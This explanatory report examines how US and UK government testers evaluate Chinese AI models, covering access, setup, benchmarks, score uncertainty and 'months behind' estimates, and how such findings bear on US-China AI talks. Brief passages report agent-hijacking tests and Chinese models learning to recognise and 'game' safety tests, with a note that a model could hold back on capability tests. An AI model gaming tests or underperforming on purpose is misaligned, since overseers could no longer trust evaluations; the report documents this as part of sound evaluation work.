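# Government Evaluations of Foreign AI Capabilities and Their Credibility in US-China Talks

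## Who evaluates foreign AI, and what the US-China talks are about

Governments test artificial intelligence (AI) systems built in other countries to learn, for example, whether those systems write software as well as the best domestic ones or can find security holes that an attacker could use. The United States and the United Kingdom run public bodies that test AI models, and since 2025 the American one has published results on Chinese models. Over the same period, the American and Chinese governments have opened talks on the dangers of AI, and American officials have said they expect the talks to cover testing methods. The weight that a government's finding about a rival's technology carries in such talks depends on how the testers reached it and on the audience.

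### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program or answering graduate-level chemistry questions, under fixed conditions and count the successes. They want to measure the model's best performance, so the result depends heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools and computing budget they use to draw out that performance. The same model may solve far more tasks with a code interpreter and fifty attempts than with no tools and one attempt. Governments mostly want to know about frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

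A safety test measures how a model behaves by default. For example, a tester might ask for working malware and record whether the model refuses. In a capability evaluation, she checks whether the model can produce malware that runs, and she may work to get around its refusals to find out. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a user can retrain it to stop refusing. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which is one reason foreign governments look at capability first.

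Companies also publish scores, usually on release day in a table that includes competitors' models. The company chooses the tests, settings and competitors, and it has a product to sell, though its numbers may well be right. Government testers can run every model on the same setup. They can also use a held-out benchmark, a set of tasks they keep private so that no developer can train a model on them.

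An intelligence estimate is a judgment by analysts, often about things outsiders cannot test, such as a model still inside a laboratory, the number of chips in a data centre or a government's plans. Analysts combine secret reporting with public information, including test scores, and state how likely they think their conclusion is and how confident they are in it. Another laboratory could in principle repeat an open evaluation, but nobody outside the agencies can repeat an estimate. When an official says a rival is "eight months behind", the official may be relying on a test, a company's table or an estimate, and the audience often cannot tell which.

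### The American and British testers, and the intelligence agencies

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new mandate. Press reports in November 2026 used another new name, CAISSI.

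Much of CAISI's 2025 mandate concerns foreign systems. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattack and in biological and chemical weapons. It assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It also looks for back doors and foreign influence in adversary systems, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome. A Chinese reader would first notice that CAISI assesses the competition while working for one side, though this doesn't prove bias.

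CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in September 2025. The testers measured the capability of DeepSeek's models. They also measured how easily an attacker could hijack software agents built on the models and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, neither of which is a measure of capability.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025, when ministers narrowed its focus to security risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and serious crime. It tests leading models, often before release and under voluntary agreements with their developers. Britain has no seat in the US-China talks. The institute's results matter here because they come from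 a second government with its own staff and tests, though Chinese officials would not regard a close American ally as neutral.

Intelligence agencies study what the public testers cannot access or publish. The American ones include the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American systems. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the joint estimates. The agencies occasionally make their claims public. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies added that the firms had probably acted with the Chinese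 government's awareness. Benchmarks could not establish these claims about conduct and knowledge.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China meeting devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to it in California the previous November. In separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed. But in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

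The subject came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Lim and Kok are more cautious, writing that the leaders discussed the idea in Beijing but did not formalise it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' general accounts of the summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity" in which the Americans advertised deals and the Chinese a doctrine. The two governments' accounts of the AI talks have since diverged in much the same way.

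Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, met in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, that it might meet again in two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he told CNBC that the follow-up would take place in Shenzhen and that he wanted a common understanding of the risks from runaway AI agents and non-state actors. The Chinese account that day, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was one sentence at the end of a trade story, saying that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

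Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists the results, including three on AI whose wording The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduced. The two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in place of "artificial intelligence".

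The Chinese government confirmed the first two and avoided the third. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency, still refers to "artificial intelligence" and describes a dialogue on its risks and benefits, a next round in November and a channel for incidents. Asked about the US term "superintelligence", the foreign ministry replied that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", which stops short of adopting it, as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

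China's Commerce Ministry gave the fuller account of how the dialogue is organized on 28 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry placed the dialogue under the existing trade consultations, led by He and Bessent, and said the two had already held the first session, which would make the November meeting the second. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November meeting as the first and attributes that to the American administration, but the fact sheet's phrase "next exchange" fits the Chinese count better.

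Neither government has explained much about the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel could work without strategic trust because it depends only on shared vulnerability. But earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

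Testing first appeared in public accounts of the talks on 10 November, in a speech Bessent gave in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to do the same for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Best practices are methods, such as how to build a test, how hard to push the model, and when in development to run it. The two governments could exchange all of these without showing each other any scores. Testing before release most naturally refers to models that each country's own companies are about to launch, so the statement contains no offer to let one side examine the other's systems.

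Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the Chinese readout, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. Bessent's account is so far the only evidence for it, and Xi's more general remark neither confirms nor contradicts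 it.

The two governments also differ on what the talks should lead to. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that they discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Guo has said that the United Nations should have the central role. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" during his visit to Shenzhen. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and that the United States was first in the field and China second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

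It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. The Korea Times took the promised "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor the Chinese readout mentions a separate session of officials. The presidents are next scheduled to meet at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies, on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Tariffs are the known unfinished business there, and Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that the American hosts have narrowed the summit's agenda to economic priorities. As of early December, neither government had announced an AI session for Miami.

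### Whether evaluations have entered the talks

An American cabinet member has said publicly that he expects an exchange of testing practice. The public record does not show that the exchange has begun or that China has agreed to it in those terms. Testing does not appear in the Xinhua bulletin, the Commerce Ministry's statement or the Shenzhen readout as Global Times carried them. There is also no public sign that negotiators put forward a particular evaluation, by CAISI, UK AISI or anyone else, or that the two sides accepted one as a common factual basis.

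The organisation of the talks makes this less surprising. The US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy handle them, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary has disagreed with Bessent over chip restrictions. Bessent may have seen evaluations in private briefings, which would leave no public record. Publicly, though, officials make comparative claims around the talks without giving a basis for them. Bessent cited no study when he said in the same CNBC interview that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips and related technology, and Trump cited none for his ranking of first and second.

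### Credibility, and why it depends on the audience

A finding is accurate if it matches the facts. Its credibility is the degree to which a given audience has good reason to change its beliefs because of it. The two can come apart, and a little probability shows how. Take the claim that a Chinese model trails the best American one by at least six months. An audience that hears an evaluator announce this should update as follows:

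odds after the announcement = odds before × (chance of the announcement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the announcement if it is false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that two listeners each think there is a 50% chance that a lag exists, and then read the same report announcing one. The first thinks the evaluator would announce a lag 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 9, so she should end up 90% sure. The second suspects that those chances are 95% and 80%. The ratio is about 1.2, so he should end up only about 54% sure, even though the report may be entirely correct. More precise test scores would not persuade him, because his doubt is about what the evaluator would have published if the scores had been different.

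A government's own leaders are usually best placed to judge its evaluations, because they can question the testers, see the secret material and judge from experience who shades the truth. Allies and the public see only the published part, though they can download an open-weight model and test it themselves. Even friendly audiences may doubt the findings. In the winter of 2021–22, American intelligence correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but French services doubted it because they thought Russia's losses would be too great. Memories of the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 added to the doubt.

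The rival government is the hardest audience to convince. It knows that American officials cite China's progress when they argue for export controls, so it has reason to expect announcements that suit them. It also knows things about its own industry that no foreign tester does, and can spot errors that others would miss. And it may have reasons to reject in public a finding it accepts in private. In September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, the three American agencies made their distillation accusation, and the Chinese government called it "groundless". It would have said so whether or not the accusation was true, so outsiders can learn very little from the denial about what Chinese officials believe.

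## Testing a foreign model: access, setup and choice of tasks

After its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in December 2025. It reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July. Later that month it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with UK AISI. The testers had few settled rules to follow. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

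Testers generally obtain the model, run it on suitable hardware and check that it works as its developer intended. They then choose tasks, fix the tools and computing budget, run the tests and estimate the uncertainty in the scores. Most setup errors make a model look weaker than it is, because misconfiguration can make it fail tasks it could otherwise solve and hardly ever helps it solve more.

### Getting hold of the model

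For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights (its trained parameters) from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did the same with DeepSeek's models and used neither company's online service. This prevents the developer from seeing the questions or changing the model during the test.

Many people use a model through its developer's service, where the company may add instructions and filters. CAISI warns that tests of those services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. So its findings describe the model as a company or an attacker would run it privately, and are a weaker guide to the developer's app.

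The American models in these comparisons are closed, so CAISI had to query them through cloud services, where engineers who run the models commercially handled the setup. CAISI's staff had to set up the Chinese models themselves. This was probably unavoidable, but it means that most of the risk of setup errors falls on the Chinese models.

Kimi K3 was harder to access. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes updated their page on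 12 August, but their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is still based on a single benchmark.

### Running it properly, and checking

Serving a model means loading it onto processors so that it can answer requests. The server needs the right settings for how much text the model can take in, how long its answers may be, how much randomness goes into them, and whether it keeps its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. If the limit on answers is too low, the server cuts the model off in the middle of a solution. If the earlier reasoning is lost, the model's answers become incoherent on long tasks. Both faults are visible in the logs, but in the final score they look the same as a lack of ability. CAISI used the settings that the developers recommended.

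CAISI also had to decide which version of GLM-5.2 to run. The weights come in a 16-bit version and a compressed 8-bit version called FP8, which stores each number less precisely and needs less memory. CAISI used FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. Compression can make a model somewhat less accurate, so a critic might suspect that the testers had handicapped it.

Testers can answer that suspicion by reproducing a score the developer has published. If they get the same number on the same test, the setup is probably sound. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score.

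This check would miss a small loss of accuracy, because the standard error on a model's GPQA-Diamond score is about two percentage points. More importantly, GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions that the model answers without tools. Some of V4 Pro's largest deficits were on long tasks in which it had to run commands and react to the results, and a matching GPQA score is weak evidence that this part of the setup worked. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of this longer kind, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to likely differences in prompts, tools and budgets.

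Small differences in setup can have large effects on scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a fixed format. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three mathematics sets, about as well as the best American models. The same weights scored 5 to 10% lower without the prompt, which would have put the model last of the five in the results table on all three sets.

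The choice of hosting company also matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November 2026 the Israeli security firm A Security tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through one fixed hosting route after earlier runs through another provider had gone wrong. CAISI avoids this problem by running the weights on its own servers.

### Choosing the tasks

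Public benchmark questions posted on the web tend to end up in developers' training data. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Evaluators call this contamination. The usual sign is that a model does much better on the public test than on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

The September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks, 13 for performance and the rest for areas such as security and censorship. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and federal agencies. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more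 tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The table that CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation shows how much the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40.0% and GPT-5 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored 40.0% on Cybench, but on one set of mathematics problems it scored 93.1%, beating every American model in the table, including GPT-5 at 91.8%. Accurate results from a single test could therefore support either the claim that China had caught up or the claim that it hadn't.

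The contrast had grown by May 2026. In its technical report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro roughly level with leading American models. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and two months later tested GLM-5.2 on eight of the nine. The table shows both sets of results in rounded percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
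|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
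| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro is within a few points of GPT-5.5 on most of the public tests but trails it by more than 30 on the two held-out ones. The table gives little evidence that this is because DeepSeek trained on the public questions. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on the held-out PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. If contamination had inflated V4 Pro's public scores, it should score well above GPT-5.4 mini on the public tests, but it doesn't, except perhaps by a few points in mathematics. Both companies' models may have gained equally from public questions, but a simpler explanation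 is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from middling ones. The mathematics sets leave almost no room for a gap because every model in the table scores at least 90% on them.

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though the benchmark's questions are public. The difficulty of the tasks therefore seems to matter more here than their secrecy.

Models rank differently on other hard tasks. A Security built new web applications with planted vulnerabilities, which no model could have seen in training, and ran each model inside its own system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, and the other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI did worse, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The firm tested a narrower skill than CAISI did, used its own commercial product,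 and included no Anthropic model. Even so, its result suggests that evaluators should not treat "cyber capability" as one quantity.

A tester who chooses tasks after seeing the results can get almost any answer. CAISI states that it committed to its overall suite beforehand, but it gives no dated list that a reader could compare. In July it changed the suite, dropping ARC-AGI-2 without giving a reason and adding a harder cyber test. ARC-AGI-2 had been one of V4 Pro's worst results, so dropping it would, if anything, have helped the Chinese side.

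### The dilemma of private tests

The case for held-out tests is strong. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds benchmarks with CAISI, argues that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments therefore need their own. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that he was presenting a set of 600 chemistry questions. NIST has applied the same principle in a separate voluntary programme by giving models "blind data" that developers are not supposed to use for training, according to Defense One (2026).

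But outsiders can't check the PortBench results because they can't read the test. CAISI has said that PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and that the score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes. It has not said how many programs there are, which languages it uses or how often faulty checks reject correct answers. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description, but the GLM-5.2 report in July contained only one paragraph about the test. If a DeepSeek engineer claimed that the tasks happened to suit American models, nobody outside CAISI could show that she was wrong. The scores of 44% and 78% may well be sound, but a Chinese official has to take an American agency's word for them.

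Private test sets also vary in how private they are. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI also has to send the questions to a cloud service to test closed American models, but it ran the Chinese models on its own servers. Any leak through testing would therefore be more likely to help the American developers, though there's no evidence that one has occurred, and contracts may forbid any use of the questions.

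The public tests don't have this weakness, and they also show a gap. Anyone who doubts the results can obtain the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive and run V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 on them. But any developer, American or Chinese, can also train on the challenges.

### Tools, budgets and safeguards

For tasks that take many steps, testers put the model inside a scaffold, a program that passes it the results of its commands and prompts it for the next step. NAAIMES (2026), best-practice guidance from an international network of government testers, leaves most of these agent tests to other documents because they raise further problems, including scaffold design and agent reliability. CAISI gives every model a standard scaffold from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. This makes the scores comparable but may lower the score of a model trained to work with different tools.

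The testers also cap how much text a model may process. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and CAISI counts them by a weighted formula:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 distinct tokens, and rereads its own history until its total input reaches 20 million, it uses 715,000 weighted tokens (200,000 for output, 115,000 for distinct input and 400,000 for total input). CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. A tight cap puts models that reason at length at a disadvantage, and a success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out is a sign that this is happening.

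UK AISI checked for this in its own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the test on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. When V4 Pro refused a task, the testers tried again a few times. They concede that they probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because they didn't adapt prompts or tools to them. CAISI uses a standard scaffold, so it may underestimate them too.

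The same token budget also costs far more with some models than with others. UK AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, a simulated network attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run the Chinese model about 70 times for the same money. Tests with a fixed number of attempts compare the models' ability, but may understate what a cheap model can do for someone with a fixed amount to spend.

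The treatment of safeguards is more contentious. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse some requests and uses a separate system to screen its inputs and outputs. To measure the most that each model can do, CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with the screening switched off. It left the trained refusals of all models in place. The downloaded Chinese models had no separate screening.

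Testing the American models with their screening off is the right way to find out which country's developers have built the more capable model. It does not measure what an ordinary attacker can get today, because the public versions have the screening on. The American scores are also hard for foreigners to reproduce, because only the developer can switch the screening off.

CAISI turns the screening back on for its safeguard and security tests, which is also reasonable because those tests concern what the public can use. But one chart then shows an American model at its most capable and another shows it at its safest, when nobody can use a version that is both. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. In the same report, the best of 31 publicly known attacks all failed to hijack an agent built on GLM-5.2. That is a marked change from September 2025, when NIST reported that agents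 based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.

Testers also have to consider whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes research in which Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. In one scenario, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Test awareness mainly threatens safety tests, but a model could in principle also hold back on a capability test, and CAISI describes no check for that in its V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports.

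### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two institutes gave Kimi K3 two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks built on real security holes in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per task, for steps ranging from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, which the American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

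The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

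The institutes do not name the American models, calling them only "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models", and the headline summary of Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, described them as "unnamed". In its earlier GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. No combination of these averages the 76.2% reported for the unnamed models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in UK AISI's earlier tests, while the strongest models in the July report managed six or seven. The unnamed models were probably newer, though a change of setup could have contributed to the higher scores.

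K3's gap depends heavily on which models it is compared with. It trails the unnamed group by 44 points, but trails the earlier scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by only 6 to 9. The true difference from those two may be a few points larger, since GLM-5.2 scored higher in the later report than in the earlier one. The 44-point gap is the fair measure of how far K3 is from the best, but without the models' names, readers can't confirm it, work out how much the American models differ, or tell whether any of them were publicly available. The institutes give no reason for withholding the names, though one explanation would be that they had confidential access to models before release.

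### How uncertain the scores are

A score is an estimate, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and because different tasks would have given a different result. For a test with *n* independent tasks and a success rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive, so its standard error is 2.9 percentage points, which matches the margin that CAISI reports. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from roughly 34% to 45%. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 43.8% with a standard error of 5.4 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% with a standard error of 2.6. The gap of 34 points is nearly six times its own standard error, so chance can't explain it, though chance could easily explain V4 Pro's two-point lead over GLM-5.2 on the same test.

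The error bars for individual benchmarks show one standard error in the GLM-5.2 report but 95% intervals in the Kimi K3 report, so the same uncertainty looks about twice as large in the K3 charts. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is therefore more useful than the success rate.

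The published errors can also be too small. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's first ExploitBench score as 21.4 ± 0.9. It doesn't state the formula, but treating every flag in three runs of all 41 tasks as independent gives 0.9. Flags on the same task are far from independent, because a model that can't crash a program is unlikely to take control of it. If CAISI did calculate the error this way, the real uncertainty is larger. NIST itself has published statistical guidance that distinguishes a model's accuracy on one benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar tasks, and ExecutiveGov notes that the two need separate calculations.

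GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench rose without explanation from 21.4% in the report dated 8 July, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, to 24.4% in the joint report six days later. If both scores had a standard error of 0.9, a three-point difference would arise by chance only about once in fifty times. Larger, more realistic errors would make it less surprising, but a change in setup is an equally plausible explanation. For the first report, CAISI used its own version of the benchmark, with a limit of 300 messages per task and a setting called AutoNudge switched on. The joint report gives none of these details and doesn't mention the earlier score. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion about Kimi K3, but a rival's experts could fairly ask which setup was right.

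V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is also uncertain because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and filled in the rest by item response theory. This method estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then predicts how often the model would solve the tasks it never attempted. It assumes that a hard task is hard for every model, so it would miss any unusual strength or weakness in the skipped ones. CAISI doesn't say how many challenges it ran or why it stopped. Refusals are a possible cause, since UK AISI met some from the same model, but neither institute makes that connection. CAISI repeated the 32% in July, still without a margin of error, and it is the only cyber score for V4 Pro in either results table. UK AISI's separate tests also put V4 Pro behind GLM-5.2, which makes the estimate more believable.

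Thorough testing takes time, and developers keep releasing new models. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release and its results on GLM-5.2 after 31 days. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered far less. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, neither of which appears in any of these evaluations.

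## Turning test scores into "months behind"

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. This figure is a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival model with the same measured ability. To calculate it, an analyst reduces each model's test scores to a single ability number, then looks up when the leading country had a model with the rival's number. Both steps involve choices, and for V4 the lag can be two months or eight depending on which tests are used.

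### From scores to one ability number

CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), which also supplied its estimate for the hacking challenges that V4 never attempted. The method comes from exam research, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

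The function σ turns any number into a probability. An AI model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Statisticians call this statistical model the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ, so a given gap in ability θ multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and CAISI scales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings, and a 200-point lead by about three.

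In the May results, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. V4's odds are then 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.29 to 1, which is a success rate of about 22%. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 would solve it about 88% of the time. The same 460-point gap therefore produces a difference of 58 percentage points on the first task and 11 on the second. This is why the two models' scores on the mathematics sets are so close.

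CAISI gives each score a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, so the gap lies between 420 and 500 points. GPT-5.5's odds of success are then 11 to 18 times V4's, and V4's success rate on the first task is between 18% and 26%.

These percentages apply to single tasks. The two models' average scores on a whole benchmark usually differ less, because a benchmark contains many tasks that both models solve and some that neither solves. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, the two models are only seven points apart.

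IRT also puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. CAISI built the May scale from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, though V4 took only nine of the benchmarks. An old model and a new model that took different tests can be compared as long as enough other models link those tests. Estimating a lag depends on such comparisons because a new Chinese model is usually matched with an older American one.

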